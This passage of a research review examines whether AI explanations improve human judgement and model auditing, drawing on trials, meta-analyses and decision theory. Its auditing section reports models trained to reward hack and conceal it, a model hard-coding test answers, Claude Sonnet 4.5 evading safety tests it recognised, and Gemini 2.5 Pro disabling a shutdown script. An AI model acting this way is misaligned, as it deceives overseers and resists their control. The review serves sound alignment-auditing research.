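*Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (Si, Goyal and colleagues, 2023), an early study of ChatGPT, already showed the trade-off. Eighty crowdworkers each judged whether 20 claims were true. The claims came from a game in which players use Wikipedia to write statements that will fool other players. One group of 16 saw only the claims. Another could also read the ten most relevant Wikipedia passages found by a search program, and a third read a verdict and explanation that GPT-3.5 had based on those passages.

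People scored 59% without help, 73% with the passages and 74% with the explanation. The explanation was much faster, at about one minute per claim compared with two and a half for the passages. But GPT-3.5's verdicts were wrong for 22% of the claims, and the averages conceal what happened on those:

| Shown with the claim | Accuracy where GPT-3.5's verdict was right | Accuracy where it was wrong |
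|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 61% | 49% |
| Ten passages | 79% | 54% |
| Verdict and explanation | 87% | 35% |
| Passages, verdict and explanation | 87% | 43% |
| Arguments for both sides, no verdict | 73% | 56% |

No group saw the verdict without the explanation, so the study cannot separate the effect of the reasons from that of being told the answer. Still, people did worse with a wrong explanation than with no help, and adding the passages reduced this harm but did not eliminate it.

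### Good reasons for a wrong answer

One false claim in that study was that the baseball manager Joe Torre ranks third in history with 2,326 wins. When asked to support it, GPT-3.5 wrote a fluent paragraph with the right team, years and number of wins. Its only error was ranking Torre third, when he ranks fifth. A reader who doesn't know baseball couldn't find that error from the paragraph alone.

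How much a convincing text should change a reader's mind depends on how often wrong answers come with one too. In terms of odds:

odds after reading = odds before × P(convincing, if right) / P(convincing, if wrong)

Suppose a model is right 75% of the time, and 90% of its explanations for right answers are convincing. If 90% of its explanations for wrong answers are also convincing, the chance that an answer with a convincing explanation is right remains 75%. If only 45% of them are, a convincing explanation raises that chance to about 86%, and an unconvincing one lowers it to about 35%. People who grow more confident after every convincing explanation, regardless of how often wrong answers come with one, will accept more right answers and more wrong ones.

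Kim and colleagues also asked people in their trial of explanations and sources to rate, on a seven-point scale, how well each response justified its answer. Explanations without sources averaged 5.52 for right answers and 5.51 for wrong ones. Responses with sources but no explanation averaged 4.45 and 3.90, so people found them less satisfying, but their ratings differed more between right and wrong answers. The researchers had asked GPT-4o to defend wrong answers that most people would have given anyway, which may have made those explanations unusually plausible.

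### Contradictions and documents

A wrong explanation sometimes contains a sign of its error. In Kim and colleagues' trial, three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. One included the claim that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent.

| Text with the AI's wrong answer | People who answered correctly |
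|---|---|
| Consistent explanation | 17% |
| No explanation | 27% |
| Self-contradictory explanation | 30% |

The first and last rows differ significantly (p = 0.002), but the contradictions arose by accident on three questions, which may have been easier. About 70% of people still gave the wrong answer, although they could have caught the error with a simple division. Participants in Si and colleagues' study also noticed contradictions, citing one about 41% of the time when they overcame a wrong explanation. This protection works only when the model contradicts itself, so a model that writes more coherently would remove it without necessarily being right more often.

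Sources let people check an explanation against something outside the text. When the AI was wrong, participants in Kim and colleagues' study answered correctly 37% of the time if they had opened a source and 24% if they were given sources but opened none. Participants chose whether to open sources, so those who did may simply have been more careful. The researchers also found that the sources were real and mostly accurate, which people cannot assume about every link a chatbot supplies.

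Warren and colleagues ran a fact-checking trial with Qwen2.5-14B, a fairly small model that anyone can download. Some participants saw an explanation of the model's verdict, while others saw an explanation of its uncertainty, which pointed out where the documents behind the verdict agreed or conflicted with the claim. All but three of 208 people opened those documents.

| Shown with the verdict and certainty score | Used right verdicts | Used wrong verdicts |
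|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 73% | 36% |
| Explanation of the verdict | 76% | 39% |
| Explanation of the uncertainty | 71% | 32% |

Because the explanations made no significant difference, Warren and colleagues infer that access to evidence can prevent explanations from causing over-reliance. This is plausible, but everyone in the trial had the documents, so it did not test whether the same explanations would have caused over-reliance without them.

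### Arguments for both answers

If a model can argue equally well for either answer, one remedy is to show people both arguments. Si and colleagues tried this with one of their groups. Compared with the one-sided explanation, accuracy rose from 35% to 56% on claims where GPT-3.5's verdict was wrong, but fell from 87% to 73% where it was right. On those figures, showing both sides pays off only if the model is right less than 60% of the time:

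14 × p = 21 × (1 − p), so p = 0.6

GPT-3.5 was right 78% of the time. The group that read both arguments never saw its verdict, which probably explains part of the loss. GPT-3.5 also helped this group by sometimes failing to defend one of the answers, which a better writer would not do. In about 27% of their comments, people reported that both arguments led to the same answer for this reason.

Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, tested a similar idea for supervising AI systems with more expertise than their supervisors. They gave 192 people four two-choice questions on law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. All participants could question GPT-3.5 in a chat window and knew that it was usually right. Half first read a model's arguments for both answers, and 73% of their final answers were correct, compared with 69% for the other half and 75%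 for GPT-3.5 alone. The benefit of the arguments was not significant overall (p = 0.43). In an exploratory analysis, the arguments helped on questions that GPT-3.5 had got wrong (p < 0.001), but people who read them also gave less accurate probabilities for their answers (p = 0.006).

The most favourable report comes from *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026). High-school graduates saw eight problems from a very hard Indian engineering entrance exam, with answers from the reasoning model DeepSeek R1, half of which were wrong. A related model, DeepSeek V3, wrote the arguments, and another group saw R1's reasoning trace, the long working text it generates before answering. Each group had 25 people.

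| Shown with the answer | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | Judged correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60% | 54% | 54% |
| Argument for the answer | 74% | 58% | 58% |
| Arguments for and against | 68% | 47% | 60% |
| Full reasoning trace | 75% | 54% | 60% |
| Summary of the trace | 66% | 51% | 56% |

Palod and colleagues conclude that only the two-sided arguments helped people tell right answers from wrong ones. Their figures don't support this, because people who saw the full trace judged as many answers correctly as people who saw the two-sided arguments. Those with the full trace accepted many more right answers than people who saw no explanation, and about as many wrong ones. Palod and colleagues also claim that traces and one-sided arguments increased "false trust", which they define as the share of accepted answers that were wrong. But that share fell from 47%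 without any explanation to between 41% and 44% with each kind of explanation.

The differences are also small for groups of this size. Each group judged about 100 wrong answers, and the group shown two-sided arguments accepted about seven fewer than the group shown no explanation, which could easily be chance. People most often rated the one-sided argument as helpful for understanding how the AI had reached its answer, although V3 wrote it afterwards and it had no connection to R1's reasoning.

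### A reason for every option

Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) report the clearest success, in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*. They gave 80 university students ten logical reasoning questions from the LSAT, along with GPT-5's answers, six of which were correct. One group of 20 saw only the answers. Each of the others also saw either GPT-5's probability for each option, explanations written by GPT-5, or the expert explanations from Bansal's trial.

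| Shown with the AI's answer | Accuracy when the AI was right | Accuracy when it was wrong | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |
| Expert explanations | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| GPT-5's explanations | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |

GPT-5's explanations raised people's accuracy by 24 points compared with showing the answer alone (p < 0.001). The group that saw them was the only one to beat the AI's own accuracy of 60%, and it did better than the other groups both when the AI was right and when it was wrong.

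The prompt may explain this result. It called for one or two sentences from GPT-5 on each of the four options, describing the option and how it related to the argument in the question. Students could compare these descriptions with one another and with the question, which contained all the information needed to answer it. Even when GPT-5 chose the wrong option, its description of the right one may have been good enough for some students to recognise it as correct.

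The same team found no such benefit with visual puzzles, in which 100 other students picked the missing picture in a pattern. Seeing the AI's answer raised accuracy a great deal, but adding explanations from Claude 3.7 Sonnet did not raise it significantly further. Students who read the explanations corrected only 16% of the AI's wrong answers. Cohen and colleagues suggest that words suit verbal problems better than spatial ones. But the prompts also differed. The puzzle prompt asked only for the logic behind the best choice, so Claude's text argued for one answer, much like the explanations that had failed elsewhere.

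The size of the LSAT gain is uncertain because the study had 20 students per group and only ten questions. Researchers could repeat it, showing one group GPT-5's remarks on all four options and another group only the remarks on the option GPT-5 chose. This would show how much of the gain came from having alternatives to compare.

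## Explanations used to find hidden flaws in a model

Students who read GPT-5's remarks on an LSAT question could check them against the question. Someone auditing a model has a harder job, because they are looking for a fault that nobody has identified yet. This also makes audits hard to score. If an auditor reports that a chatbot secretly favours one country, there may be no way to check the report.

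Researchers can test whether explanations help people find hidden flaws by planting a flaw themselves. They train a model to misbehave in a known way, give it to auditors who don't know what to look for, and count how often the auditors find the flaw with and without a particular tool. *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools* (Casper, Li et al., 2023) explains why this suits interpretability research. An ordinary test set reveals a failure only if it includes inputs that trigger it, so explanations should be most valuable for failures that test sets miss. A planted flaw can be just as hard to find, but the researchers know what it is and can check the auditors' findings against it.

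Researchers also have to avoid giving the flaw away by accident. In *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model through queries* (2026), the auditor, GPT-6 Astra, could only send queries to the models, and the researchers first checked that all 32 flawed models replied in the same form as their sound counterparts.

### Hospital tags and forks

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, trained image classifiers to rely on irrelevant cues, such as a hospital's tag on an X-ray. They then asked 200 people to rate dog-breed classifiers from 1 (definitely would not recommend) to 5 (definitely would). Some participants had a warning about possible irrelevant cues and the others did not. These are the median ratings:

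| Shown with the predictions | Sound model, no warning | Flawed model, no warning | Flawed model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Heat map | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Importance of named concepts | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Most influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Adebayo and colleagues conclude that without a warning, no explanation led people to conclusively reject a flawed model. That is true, since a rating of 3 means undecided, but the first two kinds of explanation lowered the ratings of flawed models without lowering those of sound ones. The training images lowered both, so they may only have made people more doubtful in general.

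Heat maps can also raise false alarms. In tests without participants, they often highlighted the irrelevant cue even when the model was ignoring it. A follow-up, *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022), found that explanations contain a good deal of information about unknown cues, so part of the difficulty may come from how people use them.

Casper and colleagues planted 12 triggers in an image classifier. One trigger was a fork, which made the classifier label some photographs as cicadas. They tested nine tools that generate pictures of whatever makes the classifier give a certain label, and asked 1,000 people to use the pictures to pick the real trigger from eight options. Random guessing would succeed 12.5% of the time, and no single tool got people above 50%. Every tool failed when the trigger was a style that covered the whole image, such as wood grain. A real auditor would not have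 eight options to choose from, and so would find the trigger less often than these people did.

### Four teams and a hidden objective

Much of the later work is modeled on *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), by Marks, Treutlein and colleagues. They trained a language model to exploit flaws in how its training was graded, which is called reward hacking, and to conceal this. Teams who did not know the objective then investigated the model. Three of the four teams found it, according to *AuditBench* (2026), by Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues.

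This shows that people could discover the objective with what they had, but not how much interpretability tools contributed. Measuring that would take many comparable teams with and without the tools. Only one of the four teams failed, and by chance alone it would be any particular team a quarter of the time, so even a perfect match between tools and success would be weak evidence. Researchers do credit one tool, the sparse autoencoder (SAE), with extracting a hidden goal (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*). An SAE splits the numbers inside a network into thousands of features, only a few of which are active at once. Ideally, each feature corresponds to something recognisable, such as insults or legal language.

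Games with human teams are also hard to repeat, because auditors who have learned the answer cannot play again. Most later studies therefore use AI agents as auditors.

### Was this model trained on toxic comments?

Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, reduced the audit to a yes-or-no question. They trained two language models on online comments, one with toxic comments and the other without. In each test, the decider saw a piece of text and the continuation that one of the two models had written, and had to judge whether that model was toxic. The five explanations were descriptions of the one, two, three, four or five most important SAE features. The table shows how each changed accuracy, in percentage points, compared with the text and continuation alone:

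| Features shown | Average effect | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | −1 to +1 |
| 2 | 0 | −1 to +7 |
| 3 | +2 | +1 to +3 |
| 4 | +3 | +2 to +4 |
| 5 | +4 | +3 to +5 |

(The +7 is out of line with the other limits and may be a misprint.) The gains are small, and the deciders left much of the available information unused, according to Guo and colleagues' own decision-theoretic measures. The task also differed from most audits, in which an auditor can collect hundreds of outputs from the same model before deciding.

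Guo and colleagues simulated all the human decisions by prompting a language model, Qwen3-14B. They began the prompt with features by telling Qwen that it was a security analyst, but left this out of the prompt without features. This difference could have affected the comparison. However, the prompt with one feature had the same opening and no measurable effect, so the opening probably does not explain the rise from one feature to five.

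The bigger problem is that Michie's standard concerns human performance, so none of the figures in Guo and colleagues' table measures the effect of an explanation in his sense. The narrow intervals show how one model's answers varied between texts. Testing more texts would narrow them further but wouldn't make them better at predicting what people would do. In Hong and Roth's study, explanations helped language models far more than they helped human volunteers.

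Trials with agents are still useful if agents will do the auditing. A tool that helps agents find flaws is worth having even if no person can read its output. But researchers would be judging the tool as a component of an automated system, and would have to test it with people before claiming that it helps people understand anything.

### Fifty-six models with secrets

*Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents* (Bricken, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gave AI agents the game that the four human teams had played. An agent with chat, data analysis and interpretability tools found the hidden objective 13% of the time. Agents tended to fixate on their first ideas. Pooling the findings of many agents raised the rate to 42%.

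*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) tested a newer tool on the same model. One language model describes the target's internal numbers in plain English, and a second tries to reconstruct the numbers from the description. Training rewards descriptions that allow an accurate reconstruction. Agents with these descriptions did better than agents with other tools, and some succeeded without seeing the data that had caused the misbehaviour. Most attempts still failed. *What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say* (Dubach, 2026) puts the success rate at 12% to 15%, four to five times that of the baselines. The descriptions can also get details wrong. Given a text about a dynasty, a description might name a king whom the text never mentions.

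These success rates all come from a single flawed model. Sheshadri and colleagues built 56, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as constant flattery or a preference for Russia's interests. They made four models for each behaviour by combining two ways of teaching it with two ways of training the model not to confess. The auditor, Claude Haiku 4.5, a fairly small model from 2025, investigated each model 16 times with each tool. A run succeeded if any of its ten final guesses was right.

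| Added to ordinary chat | Successful runs |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Many raw texts for the model to continue | 58.0% |
| Many prompts that make the model write the user's messages | 53.2% |
| Many answers begun for the model to finish | 51.6% |
| Internal "steering" towards honesty | 22.3% |

In the three most successful tools, a helper model writes varied prompts and collects the audited model's replies, without examining its internals. When the auditor had to write such prompts itself, it did no better than with ordinary chat.

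Tools that look inside the model helped with only some models. Five such tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on models that had learned their behaviour from documents describing it and had the weaker training against confessing. The same tools lowered the rate by nearly four points on models with the stronger training. Honesty steering did harm because the steered models often admitted to faults they did not have, and the auditor pursued these false leads.

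A tool can also provide the right clue without the auditor recognising it. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by hard-coding the answers to the tests. The SAE pointed to features for the format of competitive programming problems, but the auditor kept asking generic coding questions. Sheshadri and colleagues call this the "tool-to-agent gap" and expect it may narrow as agents improve. Jabbour's clinicians had a related problem when they followed the biased ratings despite seeing heat maps that highlighted irrelevant bones.

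### Asking the model first

An auditor can ask a model why it did something. Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026), in *Pando*, point out that a tool may therefore seem to reveal hidden information that a well-chosen question would also have revealed. To separate what the tools add from what questioning provides, they trained 720 small models to make yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to buy a car, using a secret rule about one to four of ten listed facts. Some models also learned to give their true reasons, some to give false ones, and some to give none.

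The auditor saw ten of a model's decisions, wrote a rule, and used it to predict further decisions, so this tests simulatability. GPT-5.1 wrote the rules and GPT-4.1 applied them.

| Added to the ten decisions | Model gives no reasons | True reasons | False reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 75.0% | 73.0% | 75.0% |
| The model's answer when prompted with "because" | 76.4% | 81.8% | 73.1% |
| Relevance patching | 79.7% | 79.4% | 78.7% |
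| SAE features | 74.9% | 72.0% | 74.9% |
| Circuit tracing | 73.3% | 70.7% | 75.5% |

When the models gave honest reasons, asking them worked best. Otherwise the best tool was relevance patching, which estimates how much each fact contributed to the decision. It improved scores by about four or five points, though each score had a margin of error of about two points. SAEs and circuit tracing, which maps the steps of a computation, did not reliably improve scores. Zhong and colleagues found that the signals from many of these tools mostly reflected which facts were present and hardly reflected which ones the rule used.

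A simple program with no access to the model's internals scored almost as well as relevance patching. It listed decision rules that fitted the ten examples and took a majority vote among them, scoring 77.1%, 76.3% and 78.5%. The form of the rule was built into the program, whereas a real auditor would not know it. Still, the result suggests that knowing what kind of flaw to look for can help almost as much as the best tool.

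### How planted flaws differ from real ones

Researchers call models with planted behaviours "model organisms", a term borrowed from biology. Results from these models apply to flaws that arise by themselves only if the planted flaws resemble them, and *Would this change your answer?* (2026) notes that it is unclear whether a tool's benefit carries over to those flaws. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and Fornasiere (2026) trained 61 small models by seven methods and found that the method strongly affected how easily tools could reveal the planted behaviour. Methods closer to ordinary training often made the behaviour harder to find.

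Planting flaws in a model can also make tools look worse than they are. *How to train your model organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, 2026) examined 80 of the *Pando* models and found that the original training had damaged their ability to hold a conversation. A model trained to produce only "yes" or "no" may give no reasons because it has lost the habit of writing sentences, not because it is hiding anything. Wang and colleagues retrained all 80 models with a gentler method. One tool, which translates a network's intermediate numbers into words, tended to improve most on the models whose general abilities had recovered most.

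Explanations have sometimes led people to a flaw that nobody planted. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 occasionally answered English messages in Russian. Plain-English descriptions of its internal numbers suggested that the model was representing the user as a native Russian speaker. This led Fraser-Taliente and colleagues to faulty training data, in which someone had translated the questions into English but not the answers. Auditors hope for results like this, but nobody measured how long the search would have taken without the descriptions, and an engineer who saw the Russian answers might well have checked the training data anyway.

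### The pragmatic turn

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out the computations inside a network, and their most ambitious goal has been to reverse-engineer networks completely. In December 2025, Nanda and colleagues at Google DeepMind announced that they had stopped pursuing that goal. They now want researchers to test methods on "proxy tasks", which have measurable results and stand in for problems that matter.

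They attribute the change partly to their own work on SAEs. In 2024 they spent much of their time making SAEs reproduce a network's internal numbers more accurately, but could not tell how much accuracy was enough. They learned more from concrete tasks. For example, they had expected classifiers built on SAE features to cope better with unfamiliar data, but this was mostly false. They still consider SAEs useful for discovering things that nobody thought to look for.

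Their main example of success comes from Anthropic. Claude Sonnet 4.5 appeared to misbehave in 0% of safety tests because it had become good at recognising them. When researchers subtracted an internal pattern linked to that recognition, the rate rose to about 8%. This is a useful result on a real problem, but it doesn't show that explanations help people perform better, because the method changed the model's behaviour without anyone having to understand an explanation.

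Nanda and colleagues also recommend trying the simplest method first. Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down. They read its written reasoning and suspected that conflicting instructions had confused it. When they told it clearly that shutting down took priority, it always complied, so they did not need to look inside the network.

They warn that researchers can become too good at a proxy task. A lie detector that only flags phrases like "I should lie now" could score perfectly on the task and miss every liar that avoids such phrases. They also consider model organisms so artificial that findings from them may not generalise.

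One commenter objected that Newton and Darwin could not have said in advance what their theories would be good for. The blog post *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* argues that researchers should commit either to understanding the machine or to improving the score. Nanda and colleagues agree that some researchers should keep following their curiosity, but they deny that the two aims conflict, because a task can test understanding. Their example, the search for a hidden objective, is a fair one because an auditor can hardly name the objective without having learned something about the model.

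## How much an explanation can add: pooled studies and a theoretical ceiling

Heat maps raised the accuracy of factory inspectors by nearly eight points, while highlighted words did not help readers of beer reviews. One can support almost any view of explanations by choosing among trials like these. A meta-analysis makes that harder because it averages the results of every trial that meets conditions set in advance.

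Trials use different units, so the authors first convert each result to a common scale. The usual one is Hedges' g:

g = (mean score with help − mean score without it) / standard deviation

The standard deviation measures how widely individual scores vary. If it is ten points, a g of 0.5 means a gain of five points. (Hedges' version also includes a small correction for small samples.)

### What 370 results show

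The best-known meta-analysis of people working with AI is *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (2024), by Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone. It pooled 370 effect sizes from 106 experiments, according to MIT Sloan's *When humans and AI work best together*. An effect size is a single comparison, so an experiment with several groups or measures produces several. Guo and colleagues, who simulated the audit for toxic training data, describe the 370 as studies, but the meta-analysis covered only 74 studies.

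In a follow-up in *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) restate the main results. People with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64), but worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI (g = −0.23).

Of the 370 effect sizes, 172 came from conditions with explanations. Berger and colleagues, who re-analysed the same data, report that neither explanations nor showing the AI's confidence led people and AI together to beat the better of the two alone. This is weaker evidence against explanations than it sounds, because the analysis largely compares experiments with explanations to other experiments without them, and these also differed in their tasks, participants and AI quality.

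The follow-up covers generative AI, and AI agents did the searching and data extraction. By October 2026 it included 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers. People with AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but, in the 171 comparisons where this could be tested, worse than the better of the person alone and the AI alone (g = −0.35). Gains over people alone were larger when the AI gave an explanation (p = 0.002). But people alone saw neither the AI's answer nor its explanation, so the gain could have come from the answer. Vaccaro and colleagues call this part of their analysis exploratory and do not treat the link as causal.

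### Explanations compared with the answer alone

Two other meta-analyses make a more useful comparison, testing whether people do better with an answer and an explanation than with the answer alone. Schemmer, Hemmer and colleagues (2022) found only nine suitable articles for *A Meta-Analysis of the Utility of Explainable Artificial Intelligence*. Haag (2026) found 27 for *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, and the comparison with the answer alone involved 7,706 participants.

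| Analysis | Effect of adding an explanation (g) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Schemmer and colleagues | 0.07 | −0.15 to 0.30 |
| Haag, all studies | 0.09 | 0.01 to 0.16 |
| Haag, without studies at high risk of bias | 0.07 | −0.01 to 0.15 |

If individual scores have a standard deviation of ten points, Haag's main estimate is a gain of less than one point of accuracy, and even the top of its interval is less than two. Studies at high risk of bias reported larger gains, averaging 0.28, compared with 0.05 for those at low risk.

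Haag found no significant difference between kinds of explanation. The average effect was 0.11 for showing which features mattered, 0.07 for showing similar cases, and −0.02 for showing what would have changed the answer.

The two analyses define an explanation differently. Schemmer and colleagues counted a confidence score alone as an explanation. Their table therefore lists no group in Bansal's trials that saw the AI's answer without an explanation, so those trials dropped out of the comparison. Haag counted a confidence score as part of the AI's answer, which makes the test harder for explanations.

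Haag also excluded studies in which people saw explanations only after finishing a task, as preparation for the next one, and studies in which they had to predict the model's behavior. These exclusions make the remaining trials easier to compare, but they remove the trials closest to Michie's criterion, in which people study an explanation and then work without it. The pooled estimate therefore measures how much explanations help people who have them during the task.

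### Opposite results in one average

An average over unlike tasks may describe none of them. MIT Sloan gives two examples from the 2024 meta-analysis:

| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Classifying pictures of birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

Together, people and AI fell four points short of the better of the two on the review task and beat it by nine points on the bird task. The average, a gain of 2.5 points, describes neither result. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) reports a similar split in the pooled figures for the whole collection. When people were better than the AI, the combination beat both (g = 0.46), and when the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone (g = −0.54). Malone's explanation is that people who are good at a task are also better at knowing when to trust the AI.

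The overall figure therefore depends on which experiments researchers ran. Recchia and colleagues note that the 2024 analysis found no overall effect in either direction among studies from 2022 and 2023.

Schemmer and colleagues estimated that the true effect of explanations in other studies should fall between −0.59 and 0.74 (the prediction interval). Explanations could therefore do considerable good in one setting and considerable harm in another, even though their average effect is near zero.

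Berger and colleagues think that feedback accounts for some of this variation. When people saw explanations and were told the correct answers, the person and AI together tended to do better than whichever was better alone (g = 0.3, with a 95% interval from −0.18 to 0.48). When people saw explanations but got no feedback, the pair did worse (g = −0.31, from −0.48 to −0.11). But none of the 74 studies varied feedback while keeping everything else the same, and the positive estimate comes from 24 effect sizes in four papers. One of those papers reports Bansal's trials, in which people did just as well without the explanations.

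### An agent that misses nothing

None of these averages shows how large the effect could have been. How good a one-point gain is depends on whether one point or ten were available. Guo and colleagues propose using decision theory to estimate the available gain.

They first define a decision task. It consists of the possible states of the world and how common each is, the actions a person can take, and a score for each action in each state. They then imagine an ideal agent that knows exactly how often each state goes with each set of facts it might see. For any set of facts, v, the agent works out the expected score of every action and takes the best one. Its average score over all cases is:

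R(V) = average over v of [ max over a of E( u(a, s) | v ) ]

Here u(a, s) is the score for action a when the true state is s. R(V) is a ceiling because no person or machine with the same information can score higher on average. An agent with no facts about the individual case has to take the same action every time, and its score is the baseline.

Suppose a lender has to guess which of 100 applicants will repay a loan, and knows only whether each has a steady job and whether each has debts.

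| Applicants | Number | Repaid | Best guess | Correct guesses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady job, no debts | 25 | 24 | Will repay | 24 |
| Steady job, debts | 25 | 23 | Will repay | 23 |
| No steady job, no debts | 25 | 10 | Will not repay | 15 |
| No steady job, debts | 25 | 3 | Will not repay | 22 |
| Total | 100 | 60 | | 84 |

Without the two facts, the best policy is to guess that everyone will repay, which is right 60 times. With them, the ideal agent is right 84 times.

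### Why the ideal agent needs no explanation

Now suppose an AI predicts repayment for people with no steady job and no debts, and explains this by highlighting "no debts". The ideal agent already knows that only 10 of these 25 people repay. All 25 get the same prediction and the same highlight, so neither can help the agent tell the 10 who repay from the 15 who don't. It will still guess that they won't repay, and will still be right 15 times.

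The same argument works for any explanation that a program computes from the inputs and the prediction. Among cases with identical inputs and an identical prediction, the explanation is identical too, so it cannot separate those with different outcomes:

P(s | inputs, prediction, explanation) = P(s | inputs, prediction)

The agent's beliefs, actions and score stay the same. The explanation can't lower the score either, because the agent is free to ignore it. Guo and colleagues prove this with a theorem by the statistician David Blackwell, and they add that the prediction is also worthless to an ideal agent that has all of the model's inputs. In the blog post *Interpretability research already has a framework for actionability. It's called decision theory*, Hullman concludes from this that the task sets the ceiling, and no choice of explanation method can raise it.

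An explanation can therefore help only people who fail to extract everything the inputs contain, which includes everyone in the trials. Senoner's inspectors had the whole circuit board in front of them, and an ideal inspector would have found the missing component without a heat map. Guo and colleagues describe two ways people fall short. Some perceive the facts imprecisely, and an explanation may make it easier for them to work out what the facts imply. Others form sensible beliefs but choose badly, and an explanation may help them judge whether the AI's answer is right. Someone who knows nothing about how the facts relate to the outcome has no basis for judging either the answer or the explanation, so the explanation would have to include something directly informative, such as the probability that the AI is right.

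The ideal agent also starts with knowledge that a learner is trying to acquire. In the invented-chemistry trial, it would have already known which pairs of substances were exothermic, while the students had to learn the rule, so the proof doesn't imply that Metagol's rules were useless to them.

It also does not cover explanations that draw on something the person cannot see. An auditor who sees only a model's text may learn something new from an explanation based on the model's internal numbers, because two models can write the same sentence for different reasons.

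### Three values of an explanation

Guo and colleagues use the ceiling to define three quantities. Suppose the trial with the 100 loan applicants came out like this:

| Who guessed | Correct out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Anyone who always guesses "will repay" | 60 |
| People with the AI's answer | 74 |
| People with the AI's answer and explanation | 77 |
| Ideal agent with both facts | 84 |

The theoretic value is the ceiling minus the baseline, here 84 − 60 = 24 points. It is the most that anyone could gain from the facts about each applicant, and researchers can estimate it before recruiting participants. If it is tiny, the task is poorly suited to testing explanations.

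The human-complementary value is the part that people have not already captured. To calculate it, researchers give the ideal agent the decisions people made without the explanation, instead of the facts. If the agent can do no better than copy those decisions, it scores 74, which leaves a human-complementary value of 10 points.

The behavioural value is the difference the explanation actually makes, here 77 − 74 = 3 of the ten points that were still available. It is the explanatory effect, with people who saw only the AI's answer as the comparison group.

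The behavioural value can exceed the theoretic value if people start below the baseline. Suppose they scored 35 with the AI's answer and 60 with its explanation. Telling them that most applicants repay would have produced the same 25-point gain. Guo and colleagues regard such a result as a sign of a badly designed task.

### Biopsies and chest X-rays

The medical example uses hospital records and chest X-rays. The decision is whether to order a biopsy for a patient who may have a heart condition. Blood tests determine who has it. Ordering a biopsy scores 1 if the patient has the condition and 0 if not. Not ordering one scores 0.5 either way.

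The theoretic value was about 0.12, roughly a quarter of the baseline score. These are units of the scoring scheme and not percentage points of accuracy. An agent would gain 0.12 over never ordering a biopsy if, for example, it ordered one for 40% of patients and 80% of those had the condition:

0.4 × (0.8 − 0.5) = 0.12

Guo and colleagues conclude that explanations could help here. They compared four kinds, and an ideal agent would learn far less from any of them alone than from the X-rays. It would learn more from examples of similar patients than from lists of important features.

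The human-complementary value was also about 0.12, as if the human decisions had captured almost nothing. However, the researchers generated those decisions by applying a simple rule to radiologists' written reports, so the figure is a poor guide to how much a real doctor has left to gain. They also did not test the explanations on anyone, so this example has no measured behavioural value.

### Two review studies, re-examined

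The framework is more informative about trials with real participants. Guo and colleagues applied it to an earlier study of deceptive hotel reviews, where people alone had barely beaten chance, and to Bansal's beer and book reviews. The table shows how much some of the explanations changed accuracy, in percentage points:

| Reviews | Explanation | Behavioural value | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
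| Deceptive hotel reviews | Influential words highlighted | +10 | 7 to 13 |
| Deceptive hotel reviews | Similar reviews | +8 | 4 to 11 |
| Deceptive hotel reviews | Random words highlighted | +7 | 3 to 10 |
| Beer | Words for the AI's answer | −1 | −2 to 0 |
| Beer | Words for both answers | −2 | −3 to −1 |
| Books | Words for the AI's answer | +1 | 0 to 2 |
| Books | Phrases chosen by an expert | 0 | −1 to +1 |

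Without explanations, people's decisions about hotel reviews captured about a fifth of the theoretic value, or roughly 10 points out of 50 by the paper's rounded figures. The real explanations added 8 to 10 of the remaining 40 or so points. An ideal agent could have gained perhaps 10 to 15 points from the explanations alone. The rest of the 40 depended on information in the text of the reviews, which an explanation could only have helped people find.

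The random highlights raised accuracy by seven points, even though they contain almost no information about what makes a review deceptive. A likely reason is that highlights of any kind made people more willing to follow the AI, which was far more accurate than they were. If so, only about three of the ten points gained with the real highlights came from highlighting the right words, and even that difference is uncertain given these intervals.

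On beer reviews, people who saw the AI's answer and confidence were already right 89% of the time, so an explanation could have added at most 11 points. Guo and colleagues also found that, for both beer and books, nearly all the explanations contained almost no information that people's own decisions had missed. They argue that researchers who had done this analysis first would have known not to expect much from the explanations.

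That seems right as a warning but too strong as a prediction. In Guo and colleagues' theory, an explanation with no new information can still help people use the text in front of them, and the random highlights raised accuracy even though they carried almost no information. They acknowledge elsewhere that ranking explanations by how much they reveal may not match how well they work. Their suggestion to test people without explanations first is still good, because it takes little effort and shows where people need help.

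### What people know and the data omit

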